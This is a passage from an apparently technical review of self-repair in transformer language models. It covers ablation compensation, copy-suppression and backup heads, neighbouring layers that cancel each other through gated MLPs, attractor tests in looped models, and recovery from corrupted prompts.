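The MLPs can respond this way without detecting damage. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. If an experimenter removes the earlier component, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula therefore gives a self-repair of 0.7x, although the later component followed the same rule in both runs. They call this anti-erasure.

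### Single heads and the effect of normalisation

Rushing and Nanda then removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models running on ordinary text. They examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, one neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

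Some of the measured repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a scale S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and every remaining logit grows. The change in the correct token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a competing token has 13, and a head adds 0.5 to the correct token only. If removing the head raises S/S′ to 1.02, the correct logit falls to 14.79 instead of 14.5, so by the formula 0.29 of the lost 0.5 has returned. But the competing logit rises to 13.26, so the correct token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, barely more than the 1.50 it would have been without rescaling.

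Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this figure rough.

### Copy suppression and backup heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how one head in GPT-2 small counteracts earlier components. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

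If an experimenter removes the earlier heads that copied the word, this head suppresses less, which counts as self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured how much repair works this way, using sentences with the last word missing. For example, if John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands something to someone, the missing word should be "John". In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the name to the output. After the researchers removed all three, two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

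Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had contributed little in the intact model and now copied the name. These heads attend less to a name when earlier heads have copied it. This reduction apparently doesn't depend on the name's output direction, because deleting that direction from their input changed most of them very little.

### Repair as a constant opposition

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does. They say the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model.

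They asked four models from different families whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 when the neurons take the values for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the verdict, and found that the contribution followed a straight line:

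contribution = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the components' contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they worked against the signal, and the other 16 reinforced it.

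The dose also shows why different ablations cause different amounts of repair. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 0 does not remove its information. It gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the false value, and a dose of 2 on the false statement, which doubles the original signal.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This may not contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because they measured the difference between the logits for "true" and "false", which rescaling affects much less than it affects a single logit. Swapping a neuron's value also doesn't always shorten the residual stream.

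Their law can also describe a backup head. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the head contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes. The law therefore changes the account of how compensation works, making it gradual and without a trigger, but a head that contributed nothing before still supplies part of the answer once the signal is gone. The main evidence for the law comes from a single true-or-false task.

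*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish silent backups from components that do nothing. Its method removes the main components, then identifies others whose removal has become more harmful. The method recovered the known backup heads in the name task, and the paper extends it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

Copy suppression and backup may also depend on different signals. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing, one by one, ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, which are heads that fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. Copy suppression weakened again, but the backup heads hardly responded, so their signal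 must arrive at least partly by an indirect route.

A small loss after removing a component can also mean that other components were already doing the same job. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, have no backups. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the measured benefit from repetition by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The paper calls this compensation, but these figures alone can't show whether other heads took over after the removal or were already doing the same job.

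### Deleting and swapping whole layers

The same ambiguity affects the best-known evidence that transformers are robust. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The main exception was that deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that the first layer was the only one whose deletion did serious harm. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some of the middle layers' operations can run in either order.

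These experiments measured how well the model still worked, not how much the later layers changed. If ten layers each add 0.5 to the correct token's lead, deleting one leaves a lead of 4.5, and the model makes the same prediction even if no other layer responds. Lad and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that residual connections let a network form many shallow paths that all contribute to the output, so losing one rarely changes the result.

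### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

If a layer routinely corrects earlier ones, its output should oppose theirs even in an undamaged network. This can be tested by measuring the cosine between the layer's output and the residual stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets a negative cosine as erasure, zero as a new feature and a positive cosine as amplification, and defines a model's effective depth as the point where the average cosine turns from negative to positive. Comparing the whole stream before and after a layer is no use for this test because the cosine between neighbouring states is often close to 1, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found.

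*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the outputs of every pair of layers in models from seven families, using about 100,000 tokens. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Where it appeared, the cosine between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

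If two neighbouring outputs have the same length and the cosine between them is −0.2, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The rest of the later output is perpendicular to the earlier one and doesn't contribute to the cancellation. This perpendicular component is 98% as long as the whole later output. If the later output is twice as long as the earlier one, the same cosine means that it cancels two fifths.

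Chance would rarely produce such values. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, so −0.1 is about six standard deviations below zero. Real outputs are less spread out than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers at different tokens. The standard deviation of those cosines was 0.033, so −0.1 is still about three standard deviations below zero.

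The pattern appears during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger later. The number of corrections also varies between tokens. Counting a cosine below −0.1 as a correction, the researchers found about 12.4 corrections per line break in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.6 per occurrence of "sustainability". Every additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. They suggest that tokens whose meaning depends more on context need more correction.

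Neighbouring layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier, so the researchers tested whether the first layer's output directly causes the next layer to oppose it. They multiplied that output by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The opposition increased roughly linearly with this factor. At a factor of 0, which hid the output from the next layer, that layer often wrote slightly in the same direction as the first. Beyond a factor of about 3, the response began to level off.

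### What the Jacobian analysis measures

The next layer could shrink everything the previous one wrote, or remove some parts and keep others. To tell these apart, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian J, which gives its response to a small change Δ in its input. The layer adds JΔ to the stream, so the change becomes Δ + JΔ. Whether JΔ points with or against Δ depends on the inner product Δ·JΔ, which equals Δ·J̄Δ, where

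J̄ = ½(J + Jᵀ)

J̄ is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors are orthogonal. The layer completely cancels a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, has no effect on it if the eigenvalue is 0, and increases it by 50% if the eigenvalue is 0.5.

For each of 50 opposing pairs of layers, Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's output. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, whereas in pairs that did not oppose each other, they clustered near 0. The researchers conclude that the next layer completely reverses some parts of the previous layer's output and reinforces others.

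They explain this with a hypothesis called propose-and-reject, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundred, thousand and million, and the next layer might keep only million. They say they did not explicitly test this hypothesis.

The Jacobian analysis leaves out two things. The 50 eigenvectors account for little more than 15% of the previous output's variance, so most of that output lies elsewhere. And J̄ keeps only the part of the response along the original change. Take a layer in two dimensions with

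J = [−1, −2; 2, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its J̄ has the eigenvalue −1 in every direction, which looks like complete removal. But a change of (1, 0) produces a response of (−1, 2) and leaves (0, 2) in the stream. The original change is gone, and one twice as long has appeared at right angles to it.

### Closed gates

At the end of October 2026, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, traced most of the opposition to a simpler cause. Most modern language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them. One reading, the gate, first passes through a function such as

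SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Unlike ReLU, SiLU returns slightly negative numbers when its input is negative. Suppose a neuron's output weights point along the direction of its other reading. If the gate's value is 2, SiLU gives 1.76 and the neuron amplifies that direction. If the value is −1, SiLU gives −0.27 and the neuron subtracts about a quarter of what it read. At any token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed (zero or negative). In the middle layers, between 53% and 91% of neurons have output weights that point at least partly along the direction they read. Together, their small subtractions shrink whatever the MLP reads.

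Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured whether neighbouring layers oppose each other by removing the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input. This shows how much the MLP writes in the direction of that output without receiving it, and how much less it writes when it does receive it, which they call damping. The layers oppose each other when the damping is larger than the amount written without the output. Over the training of OLMo-1B, the damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304 of the previous output's length, while the amount written without the output stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. In all ten gated models they tested, closed gates produced most or all of the damping.

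The damping was not specific to the previous layer's output for the current token. In every gated model, the MLP damped that layer's output for a different token slightly more. In nine of the ten, after the researchers removed the part that all tokens share, the MLP damped the current token's output about as much as a random direction (within 9%). They also repeated the Jacobian analysis on Patrawala and colleagues' main model and text. For the current token's output, 37% of the 50 leading eigenvalues were below −0.75 and 29% were above 0.25, compared with 41% and 16% for another token's output. The two clusters therefore appear even for an output that the layer would not be expected to correct.

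The best evidence comes from retraining. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued pretraining two models while gradually reducing the negative part of the gate function to zero. They also trained control models on the same text, leaving the function unchanged.

| Model | Average cosine at the start | Control at the end | Without negative gate values | Increase in loss over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
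| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.222 | −0.181 | +0.148 | 0.341 |

The opposition disappeared in both models, and both became worse at predicting text. The negative values therefore do something useful, but the experiment can't show that they are useful because they oppose the previous layer.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also obtained a smaller effect with the original method. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of −0.123 over the layers where Patrawala and colleagues report the pattern, and only the strongest pairs reached about −0.2.

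### Whether this is error correction

Under propose-and-reject, the next layer removes a wrong guess, which is a feature that an earlier layer wrote at full strength. The layer needs context to recognise that the guess is wrong, whereas a threshold can remove interference without context because interference is only a weak false reading. A layer that rejects guesses should also suppress feature directions most, while the correction that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for should spare feature directions and suppress generic ones.

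Shrinkage by closed gates is neither compensation nor correction. If an MLP removes 30% of everything it reads, a feature at strength 1 falls to 0.7 and noise of 0.11 falls to 0.077, so the feature is no easier to read than before. The actual shrinkage is uneven. On average, the next MLP removes 15% to 46% of a direction, depending on the model, but it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions. Features could be among the amplified directions, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out that testing this would require a dictionary of features.

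Uniform shrinkage can still protect a network from errors that enter at every layer, because it stops old errors from accumulating. It may partly explain why new errors tended to cancel old ones in the quantized Qwen3 model that Chen and colleagues studied. Qwen3 uses gated MLPs, which would shrink a rounding error like any other part of their input. Neither group tested this explanation.

Opposition between neighbouring layers cannot explain activation plateaus in general, because Heimersheim and Mendel reported plateaus in GPT-2, whose neighbouring layers do not oppose each other. GPT-2's MLPs do damp what they read, through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights, but its layers still write even more along the previous output. Damping in proportion to the input would also not produce a plateau, because it removes the same fraction of a small push as of a large one.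 A plateau requires the network to suppress small pushes almost completely and let large ones through.

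## Testing for attractors when layers repeat

Attractors would explain such a plateau. The set of states that lead to one attractor is called its basin. After a small change, the state would still be in the same basin and would return to the same attractor. A large change would move it into another basin. But most of the evidence for plateaus comes from networks that apply each layer once, where "attractor" has no strict meaning. Models that repeat their layers allow a proper test.

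### The strict test

An attractor requires a repeated map F, a fixed point or cycle, and the return of nearby states.

Whether a state returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance depends on the Jacobian J of F at that point. Small disturbances die out if every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1, but some grow if any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1. For example, the map F(z) = 0.5z + 1 has a fixed point at 2 and J = 0.5, so starting at 2.4 gives 2.2, 2.1 and 2.05. For a cycle of p states, the same test applies to the product of the Jacobians at those states.

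Eigenvalues describe only the long run. If

J = [0.5, 10; 0, 0.5]

both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one pass. It is still five times its original length after four passes and falls to about 0.2 only after ten. A model that stops after four passes would get no benefit from this attractor.

An ordinary transformer can shrink disturbances without having an attractor. Suppose layer l computes 0.5x + c(l), with a different c(l) at each layer. Each layer halves the distance between two runs that start apart, but no state stays fixed, because each layer pulls toward a different point and the network stops after the last layer. A more serious problem is that this network also halves the distance between runs on different inputs.

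### Returning to the right state

Repair has to return each damaged state to the one that its own input would have produced. If different inputs converge to the same state, the information that distinguished them is gone. Compare two loops for an input x:

z ← 0.5z

z ← 0.5z + 0.5x

The first loop receives x only as its starting state, and it takes every input to 0. The second receives x again on every pass and takes the state z to x from any starting point, so it has a separate attractor for each input. It repairs damage to z whenever the damage occurs, but it can't repair damage to x, so an error of 0.1 in x produces an error of 0.1 in the final state.

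A loop that reads its input only once can still keep different inputs apart, but the single map it repeats must then have many attractors, as a Hopfield network has for its stored patterns.

### From equilibrium models to looped language models

Dehghani and colleagues' Universal Transformer of 2018 reused one block of layers. A year later, Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, which use a numerical solver to find a state that satisfies z* = F(z*; x) and treat that state as the result of infinitely many layers. Such an equilibrium need not be an attractor, because a solver can find fixed points that repeated passes would never reach. For example, the map z ← 3 − 2z has a fixed point at 1, but every pass doubles the distance from it.

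Looped language models run a limited number of passes instead. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) treat such a model as approximating an equilibrium. If each pass multiplies distances near the fixed point by at most L, with L below 1, T passes leave at most Lᵀ of the original distance. Eight passes would leave at most 0.4% for L = 0.5 and 43% for L = 0.9. They caution that this condition holds only locally, if at all, in a trained transformer block.

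*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that is one of the most studied looped models. Two layers encode the prompt, four layers form the loop, and two more produce the prediction. The loop starts from a random state and receives the encoded prompt again on every pass. The number of passes varied randomly during training, with a mean of 32. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), random starts and repeated input push a model of this design to compute a state that depends on the input, instead of memorising a number of passes.

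Two failed training runs of Huginn converged in useless ways. In the first, each pass made the tokens' hidden states more alike, until they were the same across the whole sequence. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one.

A loop that doesn't use its previous state satisfies the strict test. It computes everything afresh from the prompt, so its Jacobian is zero and any damage disappears within one pass. But its state contains nothing worth repairing, because no pass builds on the one before. The final version of Huginn does build on earlier passes. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from zero with one pass to about 35% with 32.

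### Fixed points, cycles and drift

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama retrofitted with a loop settled quickly. Ouro, which reads the prompt only once and was trained with four passes, kept drifting.

Geiping and colleagues had also seen states in Huginn that orbit or slide steadily instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found such states for only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K, rising to 0.14% with a long system prompt. They chose the thresholds for this count by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain. Tokens also settle at different speeds, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* reports that a token's position in the text has little to do with how many passes it needs.

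Feeding the prompt in again on every pass seems to matter most for stability. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with several kinds of normalisation and found that most were stable with this repeated input and none were without it. The residual stream of one unstable model kept growing, which made the model appear to converge when measured by cosine similarity. Growth can mislead in the same way in tests with injected vectors.

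They also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number ρ multiplies the old state before each pass adds to it. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ = 0.25 the model stayed stable for 128 passes, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

The eigenvalue test is still incomplete. For three retrofitted models, Blayney and colleagues report largest eigenvalues between 0.45 and 0.52, but these describe only the linear part of the update, which also depends on the state through attention and the MLPs. In one dimension, a linear part of 0.5 and a slope of 0.7 from the other components would add up to 1.2, making the fixed point unstable. The observed convergence is better evidence of attraction, but it comes from runs without perturbations.

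### Damaged starting states

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the state of eight looped models at the last prompt position, before the first pass. They then compared each model's answers with those from runs without noise.

| | Reads the prompt on every pass | Reads the prompt once |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Huginn, Parcae, retrofitted OLMo | four Ouro models, LoopUS |
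| Noise as long as the state | not tested | Ouro answers mostly intact, LoopUS already worse |
| Noise four times as long | little change in answer quality | collapse in all five |
| Noise fifty times as long | little change in answer quality | collapse (tested only in LoopUS) |

The first group's training should make it robust to this noise. These loops already start from random states, so the noise acts as another random start, and the model receives the clean prompt again on every pass. The result shows that the loops tolerate different starting states, but no one tested them by damaging the state halfway through.

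It is also unclear whether the noisy runs reached the same states as the clean ones. At the strongest noise, the noisy runs' answers shared 39% to 77% of their words with the clean answers, depending on the model. By the last pass, the distance between noisy and clean states was still 71% to 98% of what it had been after the first. Part of this distance probably arose because the two runs had begun to write different text. Still, these figures are far from showing that each run returned to one fixed point, although Olszowiec and colleagues describe these loops as behaving exactly like fixed-point solvers.

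Random starts may not be necessary for a good model. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares otherwise matched models with and without them on ten benchmarks. With random starts, two scores were more than a point higher and four were more than a point lower. The comparison did not test whether different starts lead to the same final state.

LoopUS shows why settling is weak evidence of recovery. Nearly all its tokens settle, meaning that their last step is less than a quarter as long as their first. Yet the difference produced by noise at the start grew nine- or tenfold between the first pass and the last. With noise two or four times as long as the state, the loop still settled normally, but it converged to the wrong states, and 71% to 89% of the answers were broken text. When the Ouro models failed under strong noise, their confidence even increased, with the average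 probability of their most likely token rising from about 0.8 to about 0.9.

Several of these models wrote fluent text about topics unrelated to the prompt, such as mathematics problems. Olszowiec and colleagues call this prompt amnesia and attribute it to noise erasing the prompt from the only place where the model stored it. That can't be the whole explanation if the noise affected only the last prompt position, because attention could still have read most of the prompt from the earlier positions.

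### A local test in puzzle solvers

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) comes closest to the full local test. Park and Rusch studied two looped puzzle-solving networks, FPRM and HRM, at fixed points that correspond to solutions. At each fixed point, they computed the Jacobian and looked for the direction or plane in which disturbances fade most slowly. In FPRM, the eigenvalue for that direction is negative, so the state jumps from one side of the solution to the other. In HRM, the state spirals inward.

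If a disturbance is multiplied by r on each pass, reducing it a thousandfold takes 10 passes for r = 0.5 but 66 for r = 0.9. Park and Rusch prove that a slowly shrinking disturbance in one part of the state can keep the disturbance in the rest from shrinking any faster, because the rest keeps responding to it.

They tested this in the trained networks by taking a state already close to the solution, halving or removing its displacement along the slow direction without changing anything else, and letting the network continue running. The later states and the number of passes saved closely matched the predictions from the Jacobian.

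This is direct evidence that states return to a fixed point under the trained map. It covers only states close to a solution, in cases the researchers selected because one slow oscillation dominated, so it doesn't show how far a state can be from the solution and still return to it. Researchers still need to run an equivalent test on looped language models.

Park and Rusch also found that FPRM solved fewer puzzles when they suppressed its side-to-side motion before the answer had stabilised. Some motion around a fixed point can be part of the computation rather than an error that the network has yet to remove.

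### Attractor claims about ordinary models

Fernando and Guitchounts found in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) that displaced residual streams drifted back toward the average path through the layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) cites another of their findings, that the stream's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which its states vary, collapses with depth. Both findings suggest contraction, but not an attractor, because the layers differ. A lower effective rank could mean that the model removed noise or that it lost information.

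The strict test could apply to an ordinary transformer if one map described all its layers well enough. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a single linear map to all the steps between neighbouring layers of Qwen2.5-3B. On five test subjects, the map predicted the next state with an average error of 19%. Assuming that the state does not change gave an error of 24.5%, so the similarity of neighbouring states explains much of the map's apparent success. The map also failed completely at the first layer.

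An approximation this rough is a poor basis for deciding whether disturbances shrink. Over 30 layers, an eigenvalue of 0.98 would reduce a disturbance to 55% of its original size, while one of 1.02 would increase it to 181%.

### A basin for wrong answers

Any language model that generates text also runs a loop over tokens rather than layers, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Akarlar (2026) argues in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* that false answers are attractors of this process. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that the visible state in this kind of loop is text, so researchers can't differentiate the update directly as they would for a vector. The text also grows with every token, so the complete state never repeats.

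Akarlar sampled 20 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. For example, when completing a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes began with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon.

On eight such prompts, Akarlar then replaced one activation, just after the first generated token, with the activation from a run with the opposite outcome. At the most effective layer for each direction, this corrupted 87.5% of correct runs but repaired only 33.3% of false ones. The averages over all 28 layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that the basin of false answers is easy to enter and hard to leave.

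A simpler explanation for the gap may be that false answers are already the most common outcome, in which case almost any disturbance of a correct run may lead to one. When the model answered again without any replacement, it was correct only 10.4% of the time. Akarlar gives no matching figure for false answers, but across all 27 prompts, 55% of the original samples were false and 32% were correct. Replacing activations in correct runs with those from other correct runs would have tested this explanation, but Akarlar ran the equivalent control only for false runs.

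Akarlar also reports that repair needs sustained intervention, because success at layer 20 rose from 12.5% with one replaced step to 33.3% with four. But the same one-step replacement succeeded 20.8% and 29.2% of the time in two other experiments in the study. Each figure comes from only 24 trials, so much of the rise could be chance.

If the basin is real, its stability makes the correct answer harder to reach. A model that reliably returned to "Yangon" after every disturbance would be robust, but its answer would still be wrong.

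### How attention can merge tokens

Some of the clearest mathematical results on attraction in transformers involve attraction that destroys information. In 2023, Geshkovski and colleagues modeled tokens as particles on a sphere, with attention moving each particle toward a weighted average of the others. They showed that the particles gather into clusters in simplified models that have only attention and use the same weights at every layer.

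An example with two tokens shows why. Their vectors start at right angles, and each layer adds 10% of each vector to the other, then rescales both to length one. The angle between them falls from 90 degrees to 79 after one layer, 15 after ten and 2 after twenty. The vectors are approaching a real attractor, but at that attractor they are identical. Huginn's first failed run ended in much the same way.

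Adding MLPs does not automatically prevent this. Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* that, in networks before training, MLPs with random weights can themselves drive the tokens together. Every token passes through the same random function, so the MLPs act like noise that all tokens share, and the tokens can converge if this noise is strong enough compared with the effect of attention.

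In trained models, MLPs often do the opposite. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, add the MLP to the particle model as a force that steers each token separately. They measured the spread of token directions in GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and Llama models as

D = 1 − ‖average direction‖²

which is zero when all tokens point the same way. Attention often reduced D, and the MLP that followed often increased it again.

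The MLP helps mostly by changing the direction of the current state. When Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the part of the MLP's output at right angles to the state, the models stayed closest to their original performance. Keeping only the part along the state was about as harmful as removing the MLP.

They also applied a local stability test to approximate fixed directions in a simplified version of the dynamics. The MLPs seemed to preserve differences mostly through saddles, and less by creating separate attractors. Saddles attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others, so they can keep two tokens apart, but they also push some damaged states further away. A larger spread also doesn't mean that each token has returned to its own correct state, since adding independent noise to every token would increase D too.

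## Judging recovery from corrupted prompts and steering

When a prompt is corrupted, researchers can check whether each token returns to the state it has in the uncorrupted prompt. Many studies look mainly at the answer, though, which the network can also get right by using the uncorrupted words.

### Number sequences with wrong entries

Garg and Beck trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training data contained no errors. For the tests, they replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, and the models had to give the original next number. With 10% of the numbers set to zero, the 10-layer model was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% when 30% of the numbers were zeros and to 23% when half were.

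They call this ability "spontaneous context restoration", but the task doesn't require the model to restore anything. They never corrupt the last number before the answer. If the sequence has a constant step, the model needs only that number and the step, which it can calculate from any two intact neighbours. In a sequence of 40 numbers with 30% replaced, about 19 neighbouring pairs are intact on average. With 50% replaced, about nine are, so the prompt still contains enough information, but the model fails.

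After finetuning on sequences with half the numbers set to zero, the model kept 50% accuracy up to a corruption rate of 90%, up from 40% before finetuning, and its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. Training with 90% zeros lowered clean accuracy to 60%. Because zeros marked the corrupted positions in the finetuning data, the model may have learned to skip them, which would improve its answers without reconstructing the missing numbers.

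### What patching can settle

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find where the corruption matters. At layer 0, patching a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. By layers 3 to 4, clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from the prediction position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on reading and multiple-choice questions.

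Garg and Beck interpret the shift as repair that starts at corrupted positions and moves to clean ones, but it could equally be damage spreading. A patch at a clean position can change the answer only if attention has brought in effects of the corrupted tokens, because otherwise that position's vector would be the same as in the clean run. In the final stage, only the prediction position can affect the answer, whether the model succeeds or fails, because no attention remains after the last layer to carry information between positions.

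Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that putting clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Garg and Beck did only the sufficiency test. A clean vector from a late layer contains the results of the clean layers before it, so a successful patch doesn't show that the network could have repaired the damage at that point.

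The necessity test is also ambiguous. Suppose we put a misspelled word's vector from a middle layer into the clean run and the answer stays the same. The network may have rebuilt the word, or the rest of the prompt may make the word unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundancy to an OR gate, whose output stays the same when one of two true inputs becomes false.

Moving the vector into a prompt with no other clue to the word would separate these explanations. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Tokens to Words* with correctly spelled words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. They inserted the hidden vector of a word's last token into a word-repetition prompt. With vectors from the best layers, Llama2-7B produced the whole word 64% of the time. The same test on misspelled words would show whether the model can use the repaired vector.

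### Predicting which prompts will fail

Garg and Beck also compared the clean and corrupted vectors at the prediction position. In the 10-layer model, the cosine between them stayed near 0.95 when the model answered correctly but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. At a fixed corruption rate, the cosine predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Near the end of the network, a link between the cosine and success is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its answer from this vector. The cosine does not measure whether the damaged positions recovered. It was less informative in the language models, where successes and failures stayed about equally close to the clean run on several tasks.

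A probe that read only the corrupted prompt's last vector after the first layer predicted failure in the language models with a mean AUC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model. That could be useful in practice, but the network has had little chance to repair anything after one layer. The test also pooled prompts with different amounts of damage, and another probe at the same layer distinguished corrupted from clean prompts almost perfectly, so the failure probe may partly measure how badly damaged a prompt is.

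Garg and Beck tested how the later layers respond by moving the prediction vector from its clean value toward its corrupted one and comparing the change in the answer's logit with a linear prediction. A quarter of the way along, the linear prediction was accurate for both successes and failures. At the full distance, its error was about eight times as large for failures. This would fit activation plateaus, with successes staying on the plateau and failures crossing its edge. But failures are defined by a changed output, so some of the gap follows from the definition. Garg and Beck reply that the gap widens with distance, while a constant difference in sensitivity would keep the ratio the same. Even so, the failed runs may have crossed an edge only because the corruption moved them further.

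A shrinking disturbance also does not guarantee better answers. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos and similar noise to mathematics problems, averaged each run's vectors over all tokens, and measured the cosine distance between the clean and noisy averages. This distance shrank by 34% to 60% between the first and last layers in Phi-3.5, but by at most 5% in Llama-3, except for homophone noise. Yet on three other kinds of typing error, Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean prompts, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%.

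They also trained small add-on modules to compensate for the noise. Patching in clean vectors worked best in early layers, but modules placed there tended to do the most harm, because they disturbed every later layer even on clean prompts. So patching shows where an experimenter with the clean vectors can undo the damage, which may be a poor place for the network to learn a repair.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn against judging robustness by a single measure. They found that adversarial token substitutions disrupted GPT-2's output and internal states more than random substitutions at the same rate. A model's recovery from random typos therefore doesn't show how well it would handle the worst case.

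### Damaged words that reappear

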